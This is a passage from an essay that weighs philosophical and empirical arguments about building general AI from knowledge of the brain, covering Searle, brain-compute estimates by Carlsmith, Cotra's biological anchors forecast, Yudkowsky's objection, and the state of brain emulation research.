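Complex systems, as they use the term, gain and lose parts, draw on outside energy and change with their surroundings. Such systems are also chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. If a model of a brain is wrong by one part in a billion, and the error doubles every tenth of a second, then after three seconds (30 doublings) the error has grown about a billionfold and the prediction is useless.

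In a review of the book, Simon (2023) replies that this rules out only a perfect copy of a particular brain. Meteorologists cannot predict exactly where a hurricane will make landfall, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers don't have to predict what one person will think next to build something that thinks as well as people do. The brain itself supports this reply, because if it is chaotic, the chance movement of a few molecules will change its later activity without making the person any less intelligent.

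Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an intelligent machine would have to deal with complex systems, such as weather and markets, that it could not model accurately. Simon points out that people cannot model them accurately either. Forecasters' imperfect computer models are the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes, so if people cope with hurricanes, imperfect models are good enough for coping.

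Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith treat not knowing how to do something as proof that nobody can do it. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, because a program that could do this would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about brains. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break known laws of physics, and they do not identify a law that general AI would break. They instead cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say thought that nobody would ever find the mathematics to model complex systems. Rapaport also notes that one of their sources on complex systems describes these systems as algorithmic and comprehensible.

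The claim that engineers could achieve general AI only by emulating the nervous system is the weakest part of the case, and it looks weaker now that language models can hold conversations without emulating one. Even if that claim were true, the argument would apply only to software. Simon mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living brain cells grown in a laboratory, as artificial systems that would have the complexity Landgrebe and Smith consider essential.

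### Whether intelligence needs a living body

Every known general intelligence grew up in a living body among other people. Nobody has seen an isolated brain learn to think, which is why premise 2 mentions bodies and surroundings. The objection could mean that a thinker must have a body while it thinks, that it must have learned through one, or that it must be alive.

People can think without being able to move. In the 1990s the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking one eyelid after a stroke left him almost completely paralysed. But he had used his body normally for more than forty years before the stroke, so his case doesn't show that someone could learn to think without a body. If learning does require a body, engineers could give a machine a robot body or a simulated one. That might be slow and expensive, but the need for a body would not make general AI impossible.

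The claim that a thinker has to be alive is harder to test. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine has no living cells and so cannot make the energy-carrying molecules it would need to survive and reproduce. People need these molecules to stay alive, but Landgrebe and Smith don't show that reasoning itself requires them. A machine can run on electricity instead.

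Some evidence suggests that other materials can do what neurons do. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland describe a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea built by Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology. The designs followed what was known about cats' eyes and owls' ears, and the chips' output in response to real light and sound was very similar to that of the organs. The chips contained no brain chemicals, so brain chemicals are not necessary for those tasks. However, a retina does only the early stages of vision, and the chips don't show that the rest of the brain could be replaced with silicon.

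Another version of the objection is that a simulation of something is not the thing itself. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, as Searle pointed out, and a simulated stomach digests no food. But many intellectual tasks produce information. If a simulated mathematician produces a correct proof, mathematicians can check and use it, so it is a real proof. The distinction therefore matters much less to whether machines can do intellectual work than to whether they have experiences.

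### What a simulation may leave out

Nobody can simulate everything in a brain, and *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (Schulman, 2009) argues that nobody knows what is safe to leave out. Engineers can replace a computer's processor without understanding the programs it runs because they have a complete list of what the processor must do, but a brain has no designer to supply such a list.

Many people assume that the neuron is the brain's basic functional unit. In a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Pylyshyn thought the person would go on speaking as before, and found it absurd that the words would gradually lose their meaning. Schulman replies that this assumes a neuron's inputs and outputs are all that matter and that engineers can copy them exactly.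 If engineers can't copy them exactly, replacing the neurons slowly kills the patient.

Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience* quotes a similar warning from Searle, that treating the neuron as the brain's basic unit may be like treating the molecule as the basic unit of a car. The article also mentions evidence that a single neuron can do more than the simplest models allow. In those models, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a unit cannot fire when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay silent otherwise. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, it would need

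a > t, b > t, a + b ≤ t and t ≥ 0

The first two conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since 2t is at least t, this contradicts the third condition. Some real neurons seem able to perform this task alone, so an emulation that used the simple model for every neuron could lose some of the brain's abilities.

Small errors may also add up. Schulman asks whether a copy of a processor that was right 99.9% of the time would be good enough. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, will finish without an error only about 37% of the time. A physicist commenting on a later post by Schulman for The New Atlantis argued that neurons are so noisy that the exact biological details cannot matter. Schulman answered that the brain may well filter out small errors, but that nobody yet knows which details are noise.

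The physicist is right about random errors. If 10,000 synapses each have an independent error of 20%, their average is off by only about 0.2%, because most of the errors cancel out. But if the modeller leaves out a chemical that makes every synapse 20% stronger, the average is off by the full 20%. So the fact that a brain tolerates noise doesn't guarantee that it would tolerate losing a whole class of signals, like those missing from the worm's wiring diagram.

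Simulating every atom would avoid the problem of deciding what matters. A brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating a second of brain activity would take about 10⁴¹ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than 10¹⁵ years, which is over 200,000 times the age of the universe.

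This exposes a gap in Chalmers's argument that people will be able to emulate the brain. Computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which supports the claim that emulation is possible in principle, even if nobody knows how brains work. But a practical emulation has to leave out nearly everything, and its builders need neuroscience to know what they can safely leave out. Schulman concedes that people may be able to duplicate the mind at a very low level. He objects to people claiming to know which simplified brain would work, not to the claim that general AI is possible.

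He adds that people who copied a brain without understanding it could not improve or control the result. Chalmers partly agrees, and writes that emulating brains better would not necessarily produce more intelligent systems.

### Whether a simulation would have a mind

A perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Searle supported this with the Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in a language he doesn't understand. He later restated the argument as three axioms: programs are purely formal, meaning that they handle symbols by their shape; minds have mental contents, meaning that their thoughts are about things; and formal symbols are not enough by themselves to produce such contents. He concluded that a program is not enough to produce a mind.

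Churchland and Churchland think the axiom about formal symbols assumes nearly everything Searle wants to prove. To show why, they imagine a critic of Maxwell's idea that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough to produce luminance. He asks us to imagine a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-dark.

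The critic's conclusion is false. The waving magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but they are too weak to see and their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The critic took his failure to see or imagine the light as proof that there was none. Churchland and Churchland think Searle makes the same mistake about understanding, though they agree with him that Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese.

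Searle replied that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols have none. That is true of a program on paper, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. A better objection to the luminous room is that physicists had a detailed theory of how electromagnetic waves accounted for light's speed, reflection and other known properties, while nobody has a comparable theory of understanding. The luminous room shows that Searle's argument does not settle whether programs can have minds, but it is not evidence that they can.

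Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people, each simulating a neuron, and argued that the gymnasium would not understand Chinese either. Churchland and Churchland point out that no single neuron understands English, though a whole brain does. By their count, the simulation would also take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths, so intuitions about one gymnasium are a poor guide to whether it would understand.

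Searle's room gives the right answers, so his argument does not count against capable machines. Chalmers notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. If one of the objections about computability, bodies or missing details were right, however, a machine might fail at the tasks themselves.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Before 1903, birds showed that something heavier than air could fly under its own power, but not that a machine could carry a person. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that doubling a flying machine's dimensions multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight. Lift is proportional to wing area and the square of speed, so a machine ten times as long as a bird, with the same proportions, has to fly about three times as fast to stay up. Newcomb doubted that anyone could build a useful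 aeroplane without a new metal or a new force.

He was right about the scaling, and large aircraft do have to fly fast. But Orville and Wilbur Wright flew two months later, using a light petrol engine to reach the speed they needed. Birds had been sound evidence that such a machine was possible, even though it differed from a bird in size, materials and source of power.

The method was different too. A bird's wings provide both lift and forward thrust, while the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust, a separation that George Cayley had proposed a century earlier. They calculated lift with a standard formula,

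L = k S v² C

where S is the wing's area, v is its speed, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights' own measurements gave about 0.0033, so a designer who relied on the old value would expect half as much lift again as the wing really produced. They also tested more than a hundred small wings in a wind tunnel.

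Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards twist the tips of their wings to recover their balance, and he and his brother Orville controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings. But Orville later compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because you see what matters only once you know what to look for. Biologists didn't work out until the 1990s that many insects get much of their lift from a vortex along the front edge of the wing. The Wrights could build an aeroplane without knowing this because they understood enough about air and their machine didn't have to work like an insect.

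Churchland and Churchland make a similar point about Searle's view that an artificial mind needs causal powers equivalent to the brain's. Brains can also rot and carry viruses, but nobody would require a machine to do so, just as nobody would require an artificial flying device to lay eggs. Researchers have to find out by experiment which powers matter. With flight, people could test their choice by seeing whether the machine stayed in the air.

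### The Sun and fusion power

The Sun was also an existence proof long before anyone knew how it worked. If it burned coal, it would last only about 5,000 years at its present brightness. In the 1860s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that a Sun powered by gradual shrinking might last tens of millions of years, but geologists needed more time than that to explain the Earth's rocks. Physicists had no reason to doubt that the Sun shone just because they couldn't explain it, but seeing it shine didn't show them how to build a power station that worked the same way.

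Not knowing how brains produce intelligence doesn't refute the claim that matter can be intelligent, since brains are intelligent whether or not anyone can explain them. But it does leave people without a method for building intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci takes a similar position in Rationally Speaking (2009). He accepts that intelligence comes from a physical brain but denies that a lack of computing power is what stops people from building it.

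Physicists eventually explained how the Sun produces its energy. In 1920 Arthur Eddington suggested that it turns hydrogen into helium, and by 1939 Hans Bethe and others had worked out the main reactions. Four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.7% more than the helium atom they form, and the lost mass becomes energy according to E = mc². Fusing one kilogram of hydrogen therefore releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules, roughly as much as burning 20,000 tonnes of coal.

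Engineers could not copy the Sun's fusion even once the mechanism was understood. The reaction is so slow that a cubic metre of the Sun produces, on average, about a quarter of a watt, thousands of times less than a cubic metre of human body. The Sun is bright only because it is so large, and its gravity holds the hot gas together. Engineers have to use a faster reaction between heavier forms of hydrogen, usually at more than 100 million degrees, and confine the fuel with magnets or compress it with lasers.

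People first released large amounts of fusion energy in 1952, in a bomb. Seventy years later, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far from a working power station.

People built aeroplanes before they fully understood how animals fly, and they understood the Sun for decades without being able to build a fusion power station. Understanding a natural example is therefore not always necessary or sufficient for building an artificial one. How long it takes to build a machine once a natural example has shown it is possible also depends on problems that the example may not reveal.

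The brain is in one respect a more encouraging example for general AI than the Sun is for fusion power. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and works at body temperature, so general intelligence does not require enormous mass or heat. But nobody can yet list what a brain's parts must do for the whole to be intelligent, whereas engineers knew fairly precisely what a fusion power station had to do.

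## Estimating computing power and dates from brains

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does and predicted that machines would match people by about 2010. Gaps in neuroscience matter most for numbers like these. If neuroscientists have misjudged what synapses do by a factor of a thousand, an estimate that starts from synapses will be off by the same factor.

### From synapses to FLOP per second

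Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives one of the most detailed estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asks how many FLOP per second would be enough, with the right software, to do any intellectual task that a brain can do. His main method multiplies three quantities.

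| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The spike rate looks low because some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many earlier estimates used an average of about 100. Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence about energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

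The low figure of one FLOP per spike is enough if a synapse only raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, because that takes a single addition. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one engineer estimated that calculating this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for other details the simple model omits.

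Other reasonable choices give much larger numbers. The method assigns no FLOP to a synapse between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update might take several FLOP. The method also has to include the computation that determines whether a neuron spikes. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1.2 million FLOP per second for one neuron, or about 10¹⁷ for 10¹¹ neurons, which matches Carlsmith's upper figure without including the synapses. Some researchers have trained deep networks to predict the output of single neurons, and a few of these networks need 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per cell, or 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ for a whole brain.

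These networks may be a wasteful way to copy a neuron, and most of what they copy may not matter to thought. But nobody can show that this detail is unnecessary, because neuroscientists don't know what task most circuits perform and so can't check whether a simpler neuron would perform it as well. Carlsmith found that some experts started from a simple model that had worked in some cases and wanted evidence before adding to it, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. With so little data, the estimates depend largely on the starting assumption.

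Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. Their figures ran from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at their workshop, most people expected the requirement to fall between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

Physics gives a rough ceiling that needs hardly any neuroscience. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With its 20 watts, a brain can erase at most

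20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

The ceiling isn't certain, because a system that computed without erasing anything could exceed it, but Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need more FLOP per second than that. He puts the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%, and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. He also says that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus.

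Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, given the right design. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows that this many bricks can span the river, but a better engineer might use fewer, and someone without a design might fail with ten times as many. His estimates also assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which is often the harder requirement in practice.

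### A lifetime of computing

FLOP per second measures the computing power needed to run a system that already works. Training a system takes far more computation. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about a billion times as many to learn how.

People also spend years learning, so a simple way to get a training figure is to multiply the brain's computing by the length of an education. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds:

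(10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 (released in 2023) and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3 (2025). The GPT-4 figure is near the top of the range, and the Grok-3 figure is more than four times the top.

So if Carlsmith's range is right, companies can already afford as much computing as a brain performs in 30 years, and anyone who thinks general AI is far off needs a reason other than a shortage of computing power. But the comparison doesn't show that Grok-3 was as capable as a 30-year-old. The 30-year figure doesn't count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, whereas engineers usually start training a network from random weights. Language models also learn from far more text than anyone could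 read in 30 years, which suggests that they learn less from each example.

Grok-3's failure to match people doesn't refute the range either, because Carlsmith claimed only that this much computing would be enough with the right software. The range could still be wrong. If a machine needed 10²¹ FLOP per second, the 30-year total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the computing used to train Grok-3.

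A range of four orders of magnitude, from 10²² to 10²⁶, sounds hopelessly wide, but it matters less for dates than for amounts. If the computing that goes into the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to cross the range is

t = ln(10⁴) ÷ ln g

When g is 5, t is 5.7 years, so even if neuroscientists found exactly where in the range the brain lies, the forecast date would move by less than six years.

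The uncertainty about the brain looks small because computing is growing fast, and part of that growth comes from companies spending more. If a training run costs $1 billion, one ten thousand times larger would cost $10 trillion at the same prices. If computing instead doubled only every two years, the same ten-thousandfold increase would take about 27 years, and what neuroscientists know about synapses would matter much more.

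### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used estimates like these to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method became known as biological anchors because she based the amount of computing needed on several quantities from biology. Other people could check her inputs over time, unlike those of someone who dates general AI by the historical stage neuroscience has reached.

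One of her anchors was the computing a brain does in a lifetime. Another was the computing done by every nervous system over the course of evolution, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. For estimates between these extremes, she supposed that a network about as powerful as a brain would learn by the methods engineers already used, and asked how much training it would need. The answer depends on the horizon, the length of time the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If it needs a fixed number of attempts, training takes 86,400 times as much computing when each attempt lasts a day instead of a second, and about 30 million times as much when each lasts a year. The choice between a second and a year therefore changes the estimate by more than the whole of Carlsmith's range, and measuring neurons could not determine which horizon is right.

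Cotra weighted the anchors, combined them, and compared the result with a forecast of how much computing power people would be able to buy. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), after many forecasters had moved to much earlier dates. He thinks Cotra's main error was in estimating how fast algorithms improve. Better training methods let researchers achieve more with each FLOP, so forecasters track "effective" computing, the amount of computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Cotra had admitted that she spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She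 then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower.

By Alexander's account, Cotra's figures imply that effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 give 10.7-fold. He puts the gap in her model at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster. An error in the growth rate can therefore shift the date by about ten years. At the faster rate, an error of four orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift it by less than four years.

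Alexander says Cotra's dates would barely have changed if she had kept only one anchor, the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. He can't tell whether that was good design or luck. He also reports that when the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander counts this as a success because 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast. The data since 2020 have tested Cotra's assumptions about spending and algorithms, but not yet whether a brain's worth of computing is the right target.

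### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody should use the brain's computing power to predict when general AI will arrive. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's work, scaled it up to the whole brain and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed about when he expected, but nobody built general AI.

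In Yudkowsky's view, the date of general AI depends on three things: how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. The brain provides one data point about the third, but it comes from evolution, a process without knowledge whose methods were unlike any engineer's. The computing people need should fall as they learn more, but nobody knows how fast.

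Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake by comparing computation to energy. Nobody would predict that general AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with as many watts as a brain uses, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that predictions based on the brain's computing power seem reasonable only because people don't know how brains use computation or how a future AI would.

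He also gives a reason to think a skilled builder would need less computing power than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast machine can imitate many slow parts by taking them in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need each result before the next step can begin. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations may therefore take far fewer on a chip.

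The energy comparison overstates the case. Watts measure the power a system uses, while FLOP come closer to measuring the computing itself, and models trained with more computing have tended to perform better. Alexander points out that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected to overturn such calculations had not arrived by 2026, and that most progress since 2020 had come from larger training runs and steadily better methods. However, this record only shows that computing is a useful scale for comparing machines trained in similar ways, which is a narrower claim than Cotra's method relies on. Yudkowsky could accept it and still deny that anyone knows which point on the scale corresponds to a brain.

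A forecaster could answer that a brain-based figure is useful as an upper limit. If today's methods would work with 10³⁵ FLOP, better methods can only make the date earlier. That is a fair use of the figure, but the forecaster has to show that today's methods would work at that scale. Studying the brain can't show this, because the brain doesn't use those methods.

### A target that keeps moving

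Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, argues in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015) that the target moves away as neuroscientists learn more. This section has so far treated it as unknown but fixed. Loeb compares AI with space travel. During the twentieth century, engineers went from propeller planes to rockets, and writers imagined people spreading across the universe. Over the same period, astronomers discovered that the Sun's galaxy is one of billions. Vehicles became much faster, but the known universe grew by a far larger factor, so the share of it within reach shrank.

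Loeb thinks brain science keeps revealing more for AI to match. While futurists were comparing numbers of transistors and neurons, neuroscientists were finding that a neuron does far more than a transistor. By the time engineers can build electronic neurons like those in today's textbooks, he expects researchers to be studying details that nobody has yet observed. He allows that machines may eventually resemble human intelligence, but denies that anyone can say how long it will take. He even expects networks of simple 1950s-style neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

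The analogy fits the goal of reproducing everything in a brain, which is like wanting to visit everything in the sky. General AI is more like a trip to the Moon, which didn't get longer when astronomers discovered other galaxies. It has a fixed target, the intellectual tasks that people can do, and a discovery about neurons doesn't make those tasks harder. Such a discovery can only change estimates of how much computing the brain uses to do them.

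Discoveries have also moved estimates of the brain's computing power in both directions. Work on dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, has made single cells look more powerful. Evidence about the brain's energy use lowered the average spike rate from the 100 a second in many older estimates to one or less, which cuts the total at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ is a hundred times Moravec's figure from 1988, an increase of about 15% a year. To keep general AI permanently out of reach, the target would have to grow as fast as the available computing. If computing grew fivefold a year, it would close a 10,000-fold gap in just under six years if the target stayed fixed, and in about ten even if the target doubled every year.

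Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related argument with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in MIT Technology Review in 2011. Allen had funded the Seattle institute that makes some of the most widely used brain maps. He and Greaves were replying to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machine intelligence would transform civilisation by about 2045. They accepted that hardware might improve exponentially, but thought the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which they said doesn't grow that way. They attributed this to a "complexity brake": the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become.

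Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated how complicated the brain's design is. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of two bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes. Because much of it is repetitive, he thought it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that for the brain. A design that small could not specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a few patterns many times, and researchers would need to understand only those patterns. He added that software was improving too. On one planning problem, he wrote, computers had become about 43 million times faster in 15 years, by a factor of 1,000 from better processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

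Kurzweil is right that the genome limits how much of the brain's wiring can be innate, but a short description is not necessarily easy to understand. Turing's program fitted into 1,000 units of storage, yet he thought nobody could work it out from its replies. In 2010, responding to an earlier version of Kurzweil's argument, the biologist P. Z. Myers pointed out that the genome doesn't contain a readable plan of the brain, because the brain's structure comes from proteins and cells interacting as the embryo grows. Experience then changes the connections in ways the genome doesn't record.

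The complexity brake is therefore a good objection to forecasts that depend on neuroscientists explaining the brain by a certain date. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts that use the brain only to estimate an amount of computing power, or that don't mention the brain at all.

### Simulated brains

People who want to emulate a brain can't avoid Loeb's problem as easily, because they are trying to copy the brain itself. They also have a record of missed dates. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he told an audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has roughly 2.8 million times as many. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals, in 2013 and planned to spend about €1 billion on it over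 a decade. The project produced useful data and software, but it ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

Researchers have done better with smaller brains. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons, built from the brain's wiring map and a very simple equation for each cell. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions they tested. But the model neurons were silent until stimulated, and the model had no neuromodulators and did not learn. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that it reproduced part of an instinctive behaviour, which is much less than reproducing what one particular fly remembers.

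In late 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is more than Carlsmith's upper estimate for a human brain, yet the simulation covered only part of a mouse brain and still ran slower than real time. The two results are compatible because the team divided each neuron into many electrical compartments, while Carlsmith allowed at most 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse. The simulation was also a test of what the hardware could do. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse's cortex, so the team generated the connections from statistics and did not copy any particular mouse's cortex.

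Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory is now a bigger hardware obstacle than processing speed for brains of this size. They estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, so a whole mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes. One of the best chips of 2025 holds 288 gigabytes. If human neurons needed as much memory as mouse neurons, storing all 86 billion would take 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, which would also have to exchange signals quickly enough.

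Even with enough chips, modellers wouldn't have enough data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The largest recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm and about a million in a mouse, or roughly 1%. Wiring maps are progressing much faster than recordings. The cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of fish. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect researchers to have complete wiring maps of brains whose activity they can record only in part. They want researchers to learn how activity follows from structure in worms, flies and fish, then use that knowledge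 to fill the gaps in mammals' activity data.

The same report rates existing brain models on ten measures, such as how accurate their connections are and whether they can learn, and none scored highly on all ten. It also estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress could depend heavily on whether anyone funds more researchers.

People close to this work avoid exact dates. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans will require an enormous investment. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists now think a human emulation will eventually be built, probably a few decades from now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Sandberg and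 Bostrom an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064, but adds that the date depends on which features of neurons turn out to be essential.

### Neuroscientists' own dates

In their survey of 312 neuroscientists about memory, run between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when emulations would arrive. The respondents were 33 memory specialists and 279 people who had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. About a quarter of each group left before the end, so fewer people answered the later questions, including those about dates.

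By the survey's definition, an emulation copies a brain's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
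| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is less precise than it looks because respondents had to choose from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. Someone who thought 2112 most likely would have had to answer 2125. The sample may also be skewed, since researchers interested in emulation may have been more willing to finish a survey about it. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

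Still, only about one in ten respondents gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. The median respondent gave a 40% probability that someone could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain, using recordings only from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal before it died, the median rose to 62%.

The dates also reflect how little modellers have achieved with the worm. It has 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram has existed since 1986, but the median respondent expected emulating it to take another two decades. If that is right, the worm will be emulated about 60 years after its wiring diagram was made. The same respondents expected the human brain, which has almost 300 million times as many neurons, to be emulated 80 years after the worm.

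Chalmers's argument is compatible with these dates, since it only requires emulation within centuries. They count against the idea that emulation will be the first route to general AI, because Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2052 and many forecasters now expect it sooner. But the survey asked about a copy that behaves exactly like a particular brain, including its memories. A neuroscientist could answer 2125 and still expect general AI to be built much sooner by another method.

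## Whether building general AI requires understanding the brain

The immaturity of neuroscience implies that general AI is far off only if people must understand the brain before they can build general AI. Many sceptics draw this conclusion, but they rarely state the premise and hardly ever defend it. The premise is largely true of whole brain emulation, because its builders have to know which of the brain's details to keep. It is less obvious for other methods, where engineers might need a full theory of the brain, a few ideas from it, or nothing beyond what they already have.

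### Chomsky's window

In his interview with Katz, Chomsky imagines someone who wants to replace the physics department with endless video recordings of what happens outside a window. The biggest computer available would analyze the recordings statistically to predict what happens next. Chomsky grants that its predictions would be much better than a physicist's. A physicist can't use Newton's laws to predict when the next cyclist will ride past. But nobody would have found those laws this way, because physicists found them by setting aside most of what happens outside a window.

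Chomsky makes the same complaint about AI programs that learn statistical patterns from text. More data helps such a program approximate the archives of *The Wall Street Journal* more closely, but he thinks its makers learn nothing about language. Katz notes that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, defended statistical models and argued that AI's idea of progress was close to that of other sciences. The network that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without finding Newton's law of gravity is a small version of Chomsky's window example, and it supports his complaint.

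A machine might do intellectual work without its makers understanding how, and Chomsky himself concedes that statistical methods may lead to "some effective engineering".

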